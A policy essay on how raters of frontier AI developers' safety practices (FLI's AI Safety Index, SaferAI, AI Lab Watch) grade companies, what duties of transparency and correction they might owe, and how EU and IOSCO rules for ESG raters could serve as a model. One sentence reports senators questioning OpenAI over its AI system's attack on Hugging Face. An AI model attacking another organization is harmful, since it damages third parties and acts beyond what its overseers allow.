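# Holding the organizations that rate AI developers' safety accountable for their methods

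## Who grades AI developers, and what accountability means for a grader

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a small number of companies, known in AI policy as frontier developers. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and rivals in the United States, China and Europe. Several outside organizations now grade these companies on how carefully they handle the dangers of their own products. Newspapers report the grades, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expect regulators, investors, business customers and campaign groups to use such assessments too. An organization or person that publishes such grades is a rater, and the company being graded is the rated firm. Raters can make mistakes, and some may have a stake in the result. Financial regulators have already had to decide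 what those who score companies on environmental, social and governance matters owe to their readers and to the companies they score, but the same question is still open for raters of AI developers.

Much of the grading concerns safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a group of developers promised to publish these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had done so and that six had not, among them the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. California's law SB-53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

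### The raters and their products

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, gave each of nine companies an overall letter grade for its safety practices.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has a narrower subject, companies' risk management. Chow (2024) reported its first ratings, which were out of 5, in TIME in October 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about that first system, counts a grade above 4 as "strong" risk management and reports that no company came near it. SaferAI's researchers now grade only the text of safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI checked the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored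 highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 51%. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from other universities. (A foundation model is a large model with many possible uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition, released in December 2025. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous practice. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's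 *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but the team had changed the indicators and made several of them harder, so the fall does not reflect the companies' behaviour alone.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the site as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated with any organization. Its July 2025 scorecard gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and four other companies 5% or less (AI Lab Watch, 2025). The Future of Life Institute gives September 15, 2025 as the date of the site's last update, so the scores are now more than a year old and are best treated as a historical record.

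There are also smaller efforts. *AI Safety Policies*, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge describes as a rapid review, gave Amazon 58%. Stelling and colleagues, using different criteria, gave Amazon 18%. The gap is a good reason not to read any of these percentages as a measure of how safe a developer is.

Even the order of companies changes from one rater to the next. Stelling and colleagues score Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute both put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on how it models threats, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The other two raters also count work such as published safety research. The rankings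 can differ without any of the three raters being mistaken, but a reader who sees only one ranking cannot know that the order depends on what the rater chose to assess.

### How the Summer 2026 Index produced its grades

The Future of Life Institute's staff prepared the Summer 2026 edition in four steps, the last of which they handed to outside experts.

The staff compared companies on 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition, sorted into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Some indicators are narrow, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models' safeguards, while others cover a company's whole strategy against catastrophe. The staff also borrowed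 from other raters. For safety frameworks, they used SaferAI's set of indicators and drew on its evidence, but not its scores. For existential safety, they drew on AI Lab Watch's record of published research. The raters are therefore less independent of one another than they appear, and an error in SaferAI's evidence could affect two sets of grades.

The institute then chose the companies using Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on April 11, 2026. It also considered which firms were still investing in frontier models and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at that point, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

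The staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: the companies' policies, technical reports and research papers, the results of standard safety tests, and press investigations. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They compiled the evidence into grading sheets that covered each company on each indicator.

Seven experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. All seven were volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Each read the sheets for the domains closest to their expertise, weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and gave every company a letter grade for each domain. The letters follow the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0, and a plus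 or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. A company's domain score was the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score was the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
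| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The numbers appear to work as thresholds. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 required for a B-, so its grade is a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+. It has a C in the institute's table, but a C+ in the text of the results. Though the error is small, OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so readers citing the same document could disagree about whether its grade fell or stayed the same.

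No company scored above a C+ overall, and six of the nine failed in existential safety. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger points. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) led with that criticism and then listed the grades.

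### Ratings, audits, benchmarks and trackers

Each rating in the table is an outside rater's judgement of a company's safety practices, expressed as a grade, score or rank. Raters rely mostly on public material. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

In an audit, by contrast, an outside party examines a company's internal evidence, with access the two have agreed on. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong private practices and a thin document may score below one with a detailed document it does not follow, and that outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without an independent audit. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report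 on them. Outsiders could see that lapse, but they would not see most failures inside a company.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions that researchers give a model. The score describes the model's behaviour on those tasks, and others with access to the model can usually repeat the test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used several benchmark results as evidence on current harms, alongside lawsuits and press reports, but the overall grade is still a judgement about the company. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

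A tracker lists what companies have published or done without grading them. The simplest tracker of the Seoul commitments lists which companies have published a framework and which have not, like the count by Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had none. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, goes further and compares what the frameworks contain, such as how often each company commits to testing its models. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2025 version of it.

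The line between trackers and ratings is blurry. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote of his own scores, "I mostly see it as a collection of information". One reader reasonably replied that the site gave the scores far more prominence than the information. People will quote a percentage that appears beside a company's name, whatever its author thinks of it, so it seems right to hold the author to the standards of a rater.

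Ratings also differ in who asks for them. A company that commissions and pays for a rating has a contract with the rater, so it can complain under that contract or take its business elsewhere. Other ratings are unsolicited, meaning the company neither requested nor paid for them. The Index's ratings are unsolicited. Mistral, for example, received an F even though it did not answer the institute's survey. An unsolicited rater can be harsh without losing a fee, but the company has no contract to invoke if the rater gets something wrong.

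An auditor can have insider access to a developer without being paid by it, while unsolicited raters usually have neither access nor payment. AVERI, an organization that works on auditing AI developers, carried out an audit involving Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) quotes Miles Brundage of AVERI as saying that the organization took no compensation for it. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several developers.

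### To whom a rater answers

SaferAI's stated aims, as reposted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, include greater accountability for the private actors who shape AI. Asking the same of SaferAI and other raters requires a definition of accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a rater that posts its grading sheets online but ignores every question about them is transparent but not accountable.

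Raters already act as a forum for developers by questioning and judging them, and the Future of Life Institute says openly that it wants to create reputational pressure. Holding a rater accountable makes it the actor, and it is not obvious who should be its forum.

Readers are the natural people to hold raters accountable, since raters publish for them. They can stop trusting a careless rater, which is a serious consequence for an organization whose only asset is its credibility. But many readers learn the grades secondhand. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, listed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of the institute's own order. Few people who read it would have checked it against the original. Readers also rarely know enough about a company's internal affairs to ask the right questions.

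The rated firms know enough to check their grades, and they have good reason to look for errors. Mistral told AFP that the institute's approach did not suit the way it develops its models, which users can download and modify. That may be a sound criticism or an excuse for a bad grade, and Mistral should not be the one to decide which. A rater accountable only to the companies it grades would soon be of little use to anyone else.

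Funders can impose the most direct consequence by withdrawing their money. But Stein-Perlman says he had no funding when he started, and a funder may care more about press coverage than accuracy. Governments can compel a rater to explain itself and can fine it, as the EU now can with ESG raters. They could also use these powers against critics they dislike, and they are customers of several of the companies being rated.

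Readers therefore seem the best judges of a rater, and the rated firms the best source of hard questions, with funders and the state in supporting roles. This only works if the rater supplies what both groups need. Four duties would do most of that:

- A rater should publish its method, meaning everything that turns evidence into a grade, in enough detail for an outsider to follow how it reached a particular result.
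- It should disclose its conflicts of interest, meaning any tie or interest that could bend its judgement or that a reasonable outsider would think could bend it.
- It should give the rated firm a chance to correct factual errors and to answer the grade, and it should consider or publish the answer.
- It should date and number its versions, keep the old ones available, and explain any change to its method or to a grade it has already published.

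## Why raters might owe duties, and the arguments against

Most raters of AI developers publish their grades for free, and nobody has to read them, so it isn't obvious that raters owe anyone more than honesty. One could argue that they do because readers rely on the grades, because a grade may harm a company, or because raters should meet the standards they apply to others. These arguments support somewhat different duties, and some of the objections to them are good.

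### Readers who cannot check a grade

The reliance argument has three premises:

1. People form beliefs or make decisions because of safety grades.
2. They cannot check for themselves whether a grade is right.
3. Anyone who invites people to rely on a judgement they cannot check owes them the means to decide how far to trust it.

If the premises are true, a rater owes its readers an account of its method, its conflicts of interest and any changes it makes.

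The second premise is the easiest to support. The evidence behind the Summer 2026 Index is public, in about 85 pages of grading sheets. But the reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot recompute Anthropic's C+ or tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on it or split between a B+ and a D.

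The third premise would be too strong if it covered every published opinion. Film critics can give star ratings without explaining their formula because readers can watch the film and judge the critic. Readers of a safety grade can rarely check it this way, since they would learn that a company deserved a lower grade only if something went wrong, and perhaps not even then. Readers are also more likely to trust a panel of named experts and a score to two decimal places than an opinion column.

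### What the grades have changed so far

The first premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is uneven.

Journalists use the grades. Reuters covered the December 2025 edition of the Index in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), and public radio covered the next edition in July 2026 in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Reports of the grades can differ a good deal from the grades themselves. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" because it ranked first, but the institute had given Anthropic a C+ and written that even the strongest performers were far from adequate.

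There is much less evidence that lawmakers act on the grades. In September 2026, members of Congress called for new rules after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*). Two senators also questioned OpenAI about its AI system's attack on another company, Hugging Face (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). Even the Future of Life Institute, in a letter to the Senate that it signed that month, pointed to the summer's incidents and to whistleblowers rather than relying on its own grades (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

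Clear cases of an investor or a lawmaker citing a safety grade are hard to find, though some may read the grades without citing them. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that many institutional investors refer to the AI principles of the OECD and UNESCO, two intergovernmental bodies. eWeek recommended the Index to business customers as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves, but this does not show that any customer followed the advice.

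The companies' public reactions have been general. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI called safety "core to how we build and deploy AI" and Google DeepMind called its approach rigorous and led by science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). Neither statement committed the company to any change.

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, sees more influence than this. He told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said more than half of them had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. He was judging his own institute's influence, and he named no decision that a company had made differently.

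The participation figures give him limited support. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's own press release, reports that five of the eight companies took part in December 2025. The number was still five in 2026, out of nine companies, and xAI had dropped out. Because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, a company may reply to protect its grade without changing how it tests or releases a model. That would still show that the company cares about the grade, which supports the argument somewhat.

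If the grades strongly influenced companies, one might expect the grades to rise. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's overall grade rose. At least three fell, and the institute found that the four top-ranked companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The grades may have prompted Meta to publish the more detailed safety framework it had by the time its grade improved, but legal deadlines in the United States and the EU seem at least as likely a cause. The institute itself notes that several companies updated their frameworks as those deadlines approached.

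In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people involved in auditing algorithms, such as those that screen job applicants, and 89% agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. This is the opinion of people whose work depends on it being true, and few of them would have had safety grades for AI developers in mind in 2022.

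It seems well established that grades shape what people read about AI companies, but unproven that they change what companies, lawmakers or investors do. People who form beliefs based on grades are still relying on them, so the argument for duties still holds, but it supports lighter duties than it would if governments bought software by letter grade. The Future of Life Institute writes of policymakers who "rely on the Index". A rater that advertises its influence this way cannot reasonably answer a complaint by saying that nobody relies on it.

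### Whether reputation is enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think formal duties unnecessary, because readers can simply stop trusting a careless rater.

The survey of algorithm auditors offers some evidence for this view. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to name the best auditors, they tended to name people who publish their methods and results, so openness did not appear to damage an auditor's standing. The finding deserves some caution because Buolamwini and Raji, who were among the auditors named, also helped run the survey, and respondents may have known this.

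The same survey suggests that reputation puts only limited pressure on auditors to disclose their methods. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results, although 82% of respondents favoured making at least some of this material public. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Costanza-Chock later told Marketplace in an interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, that almost all the auditors thought disclosure should be legally required.

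Those figures don't apply directly to raters of AI developers, because unsolicited raters have no client to bind them to silence, and the main ones already publish a good deal. Half of the auditors who had no contract with the company they examined told the researchers that they always disclosed their results. More generally, it matters whose good opinion an evaluator needs. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditing firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. An auditor in that market can have an excellent reputation with its clients and none with the public. Similarly, a nonprofit rater can build its reputation on press coverage, and journalists on deadline seldom examine how indicators are weighted.

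Reputational pressure also depends on information. Readers can punish a rater for a bad method only if they can see the method, and for quietly changing a grade only if the old grade is still available. The duties to publish methods and keep old versions therefore strengthen the pressure that the sceptic hopes will be enough on its own.

### Companies that did not ask for a grade

The fairness argument rests on the premises that a low grade can harm a company, by driving away customers and recruits or reducing political goodwill, and that the company had no say in being rated. It adds that anyone who publicly judges another party, knowing the judgement may do harm, should take reasonable care over the facts and listen to the response. Together, these premises would give the company a claim to have errors corrected and its reply considered.

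The harm is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it. Kulp's Fortune story *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in a headline about "some of the worst grades possible". Such headlines probably matter to companies at least sometimes. But harm alone is no grounds for complaint, since a company that earned its F has no more right to be spared embarrassment than a restaurant that fails a hygiene inspection. The argument is for protecting companies from undeserved harm, and because nobody knows beforehand which grades contain mistakes, the protection has to apply to all of them.

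The second premise is only partly true of the Index. The institute emailed its survey on April 20, 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence, and Tegmark told AFP that his staff had "reached out many, many times" to Mistral, as NDTV reported. Mistral had a chance to respond and did not take it. But the survey only lets a company supply evidence before the reviewers assign grades, and gives it no way to point out their mistakes afterward.

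Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalizes open models like its own. One indicator does look difficult for such a company. It covers whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is hard to prevent once anyone can download the model. Mistral may regard that as a bias against its business, while the institute could answer that removable safeguards are a real danger the indicator is meant to capture. Both positions are reasonable. Fairness requires the institute to consider such a reply and explain its answer, but not to give Mistral a better grade.

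An obvious objection is that raters have no formal power. A court or regulator owes a company a hearing because it can fine the company or take its product off the market, and a rater can do neither. That is a good reason not to demand anything like a trial, with lawyers and a suspended grade, but a weaker reason to demand nothing, because ratings can still harm a company through publicity. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing firm, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that reputational risk was the only leverage auditors had, and only "sometimes". Raters who set out to apply that pressure have to accept some responsibility for its effects.

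The rated firms also have far more resources than the raters. Some are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and employ many lawyers and press officers. They can use a national newspaper to respond to a grade without the rater's help, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, so it can seem perverse to worry about protecting them from a nonprofit.

Raters do have fewer resources than the companies they rate, but not all of them are small nonprofits. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. The Future of Life Institute describes itself as the oldest and largest AI think tank in the world, has more than 35 full-time staff, and in February 2026 announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to Cumming's page. It can afford to run a correction process that Stein-Perlman could not. A false statement about a company also misinforms the readers who believe it, however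 wealthy the company is.

### The time that duties take

Answering a company's lawyers takes time that a rater could spend examining companies. This is perhaps the most serious objection to giving raters duties, because it applies to every duty and rated firms could exploit it. A developer that dislikes its grade could send a hundred trivial corrections and leave a one-person rater no time for anything else.

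The algorithm auditors had a similar worry about official accreditation, in which an approved body decides who may audit. It was among the least popular of 13 options for regulation in the 2022 survey, and 75 respondents put it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warned that accreditation could lock out independent researchers, journalists and community groups, who may be the most motivated to expose a harmful system. They still recommended considering it, since many auditors also doubted the rigour of their peers. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a later study of auditing under the EU's AI Act, likewise treats audits by researchers and civil society as vital. If duties for raters drove such people away, the public would have fewer critics to hear from and would probably trust the companies' own accounts more.

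The objection is strong against licences, fees and open-ended appeals, but much weaker against a page explaining the method, a list of funders, an email address for corrections and a dated archive. A competent rater has to write down most of its method anyway to apply it consistently. Checking facts with companies takes more effort, but it can improve the work. A journalist interviewed for the 2022 study said their team gives the company it has audited the full method, data and code, because the company has every incentive to find mistakes and the findings are stronger after it has checked them. A rater can also set a deadline for comments and ignore those that do not concern facts.

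### Raters and their own standards

The consistency argument is that raters who use a reason to judge developers should accept it when it applies to them. Raters mark developers down for withholding information and avoiding independent review because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company's claims are true. Without the same disclosure and review, outsiders often cannot tell whether a grade is sound either. This argument does not depend on whether grades affect readers' decisions or harm companies.

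The Future of Life Institute is easy to criticize on this point. In the Senate letter, it and the other signatories asked for "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" of advanced models and their development. In its 2026 survey, the institute asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. These are good questions, and a reader could reasonably ask for similar information about the institute and its reviewers.

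A defender of the institute could reply that developers have to be transparent because their products are dangerous, whereas a bad scorecard will not help anyone build a biological weapon. This does weaken the argument, so raters need not match the disclosures they demand from developers item by item, and nobody should expect an outside inspector at AI Lab Watch. But transparency also matters because outsiders should not have to take an interested party's word, and that reason applies to raters as well. Confidentiality can sometimes be justified for both developers and raters. For example, a reviewer may grade more frankly if OpenAI cannot see who gave it a D. In that case the rater should explain why it is withholding the names and publish what it safely can, such as the spread of grades.

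A charge of hypocrisy also doesn't prove that a grade is wrong. A rater that hides its funding may still be right to give xAI an F. Companies have an interest in confusing the two issues, because attacking a critic's conduct is easier than producing a missing safety framework. The consistency argument is sound only as a criticism of how the rater behaves, and doesn't justify dismissing a grade.

### How far the duties extend

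These arguments support duties about procedure, but they give no one a right to a particular grade, which remains the rater's decision. Readers need to know how a rater reached its judgement, companies need a fair chance to correct it, and consistency requires raters to be open about their own work. A rater can meet all of these demands and still be far harsher than the companies, or most readers, think reasonable. The EU's rules for ESG ratings make a similar distinction by barring authorities from interfering with the content of ratings.

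How careful a rater's procedures should be depends partly on how much people rely on its ratings. A blogger who scores five companies for a few hundred readers owes them a clear explanation and prompt corrections. If a government began to exclude suppliers with a grade below C, the same scores would need much more careful checking, whether or not the blogger wanted them used that way.

Payment adds to a rater's duties in a different way, because a rater paid by the company it grades has a reason to please it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the companies they examined had selected, paid or employed them, and compares the problem to conflicts of interest in ESG. Such ties can damage trust even when the work is open. In a case recounted by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid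 for an audit of its system, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. Although the paper set out the full method and results, other researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed it as a "third-party audit", since readers would have taken that to mean the auditors were independent. A rater that charges for its grades also has less excuse to cite cost as a reason for not checking them, because it can include that cost in its price.

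## How financial regulators came to govern raters

Financial regulators have twice decided to hold raters accountable, first for credit ratings and later for ESG ratings, which score a company or financial product on environmental, social and governance matters. Their rules are the most developed model for regulating raters of AI developers, and might already apply to a few of those raters.

### From credit ratings to ESG ratings

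A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In the years before 2008, the three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, gave their highest rating to thousands of securities backed by American home loans. When many homeowners stopped paying, the agencies downgraded the securities in large batches, and investors who had taken the top rating as a sign of safety lost a lot of money. The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies, so a strict agency could lose business to a more lenient one.

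The EU passed a regulation on credit rating agencies in 2009 and later made the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) their supervisor. It has now given ESMA the same job for ESG raters under *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), citing "significant similarities" between the two activities. After enough years, anyone can check credit ratings by seeing whether highly rated borrowers defaulted less often than the rest. No such event settles whether a company deserved a high score for its treatment of workers or for AI safety, so a supervisor of ESG or AI safety raters has to look mainly at how they work.

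Regulators became interested in ESG raters because so many investors had started to use their ratings, without a crisis comparable to 2008. Investors wanted to compare companies' records on matters such as climate change, but companies did not report on them consistently, so investors bought the comparison from raters. IOSCO's *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021) cites an estimate by the accounting firm KPMG of 160 providers worldwide, and a forecast that the market for ESG data could reach $1 billion in 2021. A few global firms dominated the market, and larger financial companies, including Standard & Poor's parent company, S&P Global, were buying specialists.

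### IOSCO's ten recommendations

Members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the body of national securities regulators, regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, according to IOSCO (2021). IOSCO held roundtables with the industry in December 2020 and sent a questionnaire to more than 65 raters, investors and rated companies in January 2021. It published draft recommendations that July, received 61 responses, and issued the final version in November.

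IOSCO found that the raters did not agree on basic definitions or make clear what their products were meant to measure, and that they disclosed too little about their methods. They covered some industries and regions much more thoroughly than others. Some raters, or firms close to them, also sold consulting to the companies they rated, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Raters and rated companies also needed to communicate better so that ratings would be based on sound information. The exercise was fairly small, and IOSCO cautioned that the comments it quoted from participants were not representative, so its findings are better evidence of which problems existed than of how common they were.

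The final report contains ten recommendations, as Mayer Brown's *IOSCO report highlights ESG data deficiencies* (2021) notes. Seven of them are for raters.

| No. | Addressed to | What they could consider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulators | Paying more attention to ESG ratings and to the firms that produce them |
| 2 | Raters | Written procedures for high-quality ratings, using public data where possible and a defined method |
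| 3 | Raters | Policies to keep decisions independent and free from political or economic interference |
| 4 | Raters | Identifying, avoiding, managing and disclosing conflicts of interest |
| 5 | Raters | Making public disclosure a priority, including disclosure of methods |
| 6 | Raters | Protecting non-public information that companies give them |
| 7 | Users | Finding out what a rating measures, how, and with what limits, before using it |
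| 8 | Raters | Collecting information from rated companies more efficiently |
| 9 | Raters | Responding to problems that rated companies point out, while staying objective |
| 10 | Rated companies | Streamlining their own disclosures on sustainability |

These recommendations cover three of the four duties proposed earlier for AI safety raters. No recommendation is specifically about the fourth, keeping dated versions and explaining changes. IOSCO also gave some responsibility to users and rated companies. By that standard, a journalist who reports a C+ should find out what it measures, and a developer that complains that its grade was based on incomplete evidence should consider publishing more.

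IOSCO's recommendations are mildly worded, each setting out what its addressees "could consider". IOSCO cannot fine anyone, and it left national regulators to decide whether to turn its advice into law. Kenway's *IOSCO firms up proposals for tighter controls of ESG ratings* reported that it also suggested these regulators encourage voluntary industry standards.

### The EU's regulation of ESG raters

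The EU chose to regulate ESG raters by law. A 2021 study for the European Commission had found conflicts of interest and opaque or inaccurate methods among the raters, and respondents to a 2022 consultation confirmed the concerns about transparency. Lawmakers also feared that member states would each write their own rules. The resulting regulation entered into force in January 2025 and began to apply on 2 July 2026.

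A rater established in the EU normally needs authorization from ESMA. ESMA has 25 working days to check that an application is complete and then 90 to decide, or 120 in more complicated cases. If ESMA misses the deadline, the application counts as rejected. An authorized rater must publish its methods, keep its ratings separate from businesses such as consulting, let rated companies check facts and file complaints, and keep records of how it reached each rating.

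Raters outside the EU have three possible routes:

- **Equivalence:** The Commission can decide that the rules in the rater's home country are equivalent to the EU's.
- **Endorsement:** An authorized EU rater in the same corporate group can take responsibility for the foreign rater's work.
- **Recognition:** A foreign rater with a low enough turnover can apply to ESMA directly, through a legal representative in the EU.

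The European Union also gave ESMA strong enforcement powers. Its officials can demand documents, question staff and inspect a rater's offices without warning. If a rater breaks the rules, ESMA can order it to stop, ban it temporarily from publishing, withdraw its authorization or fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. A rater that ignores an order can face a daily penalty of 3% of its average daily turnover for up to six months. ESMA must normally hear the rater before it imposes a penalty, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

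Regulators could use such powers to punish ratings they dislike, so Article 28 forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or methodologies when they carry out their duties under the Regulation. The preamble defends a variety of methods on economic grounds, as serving users' different needs and promoting competition. ESMA could act against a rater for hiding how much weight it gives to carbon emissions, but not for giving them too little weight.

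This line is hard to draw exactly because the Regulation also requires methods to be "rigorous" and "capable of justification", and an official cannot judge rigour without examining the method closely. Lawmakers also did not fully follow the principle. They made separate environmental, social and governance ratings the default, and they require a rater that combines the three to disclose the weights. Article 28 limits officials, but the legislature can still shape ratings by changing the law. According to the timeline in Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers*, the Commission must report on the Regulation by 2 January 2029, including on whether it and the non-interference principle have made ratings more reliable.

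Article 5 contains a lighter, temporary regime for small raters established in the EU. To qualify, a rater must stay within at least two of three limits, which ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* lists as a balance sheet of €5 million, turnover of €10 million and an average of 50 employees. ESMA's *Group-affiliated small ESG rating providers* (2025) explains that a small rater belonging to a medium-sized or large group cannot use the regime, even if it operates independently of the group.

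A small rater can register with ESMA for up to three years instead of seeking authorization. During that time, it must be independent, use rigorous methods and disclose them, and ESMA can investigate and fine it. It does not have to notify companies before rating them or run a formal complaints procedure. EU lawmakers evidently thought that even a small rater could explain its method, and that the more laborious duties could wait. This is useful guidance for AI safety raters, several of which are very small, although a correction policy can be simpler than the EU's complaints procedure.

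### The first months

Most of the system was still being set up on 2 July 2026. Existing raters could keep operating while ESMA processed their notifications and applications. The larger ones had to notify ESMA by 2 August and must apply by 2 November, which is also the deadline for small raters to notify. Any existing rater that misses the November deadline must stop operating. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) allows others, such as fund managers, to keep distributing existing raters' work until 2 November. After that, they may use only raters in ESMA's public register.

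On 13 August, ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026) contained 13 raters, all of them small ones registered under Article 5. Five were German, four Italian, two Austrian, one French and one Slovak. None was fully authorized, which is unsurprising because larger raters still had more than two months to apply.

The detailed rules were also late. According to Arendt, the Commission published those on disclosure and the separation of businesses on 28 July, and those on fines and fees two days later. MLex's *EU ESG rating providers' authorization, recognition rules published* (2026) reported that the rules on what an application must contain followed on 1 September. They too apply from 2 July, so raters were briefly subject to requirements that the EU had not yet officially published. The Commission has also postponed a measure setting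 the conditions for equivalence until at least October 2027. It is too early to tell whether any of this has improved the ratings.

Rules in other countries range from voluntary to mandatory. Japan's Financial Services Agency issued a voluntary code of conduct in 2022, and ESG raters that sign up either follow its principles or explain why they do not. India's securities regulator, SEBI, has required ESG raters to register since 2023. The UK has passed legislation that is due to bring them under its Financial Conduct Authority in 2028.

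### Could an AI safety grade already be an ESG rating?

None of the questions about the Regulation that ESMA lists as answered is about AI safety, so any answer about AI safety has to come from the Regulation's text. The European Union defines an ESG rating as an opinion, a score or a combination of the two on environmental, social and human rights, or governance factors. It must cover either the characteristics of a company or product, or its risks and impact in those areas, and it must be based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system. The definition applies whether or not the rater calls it an ESG rating.

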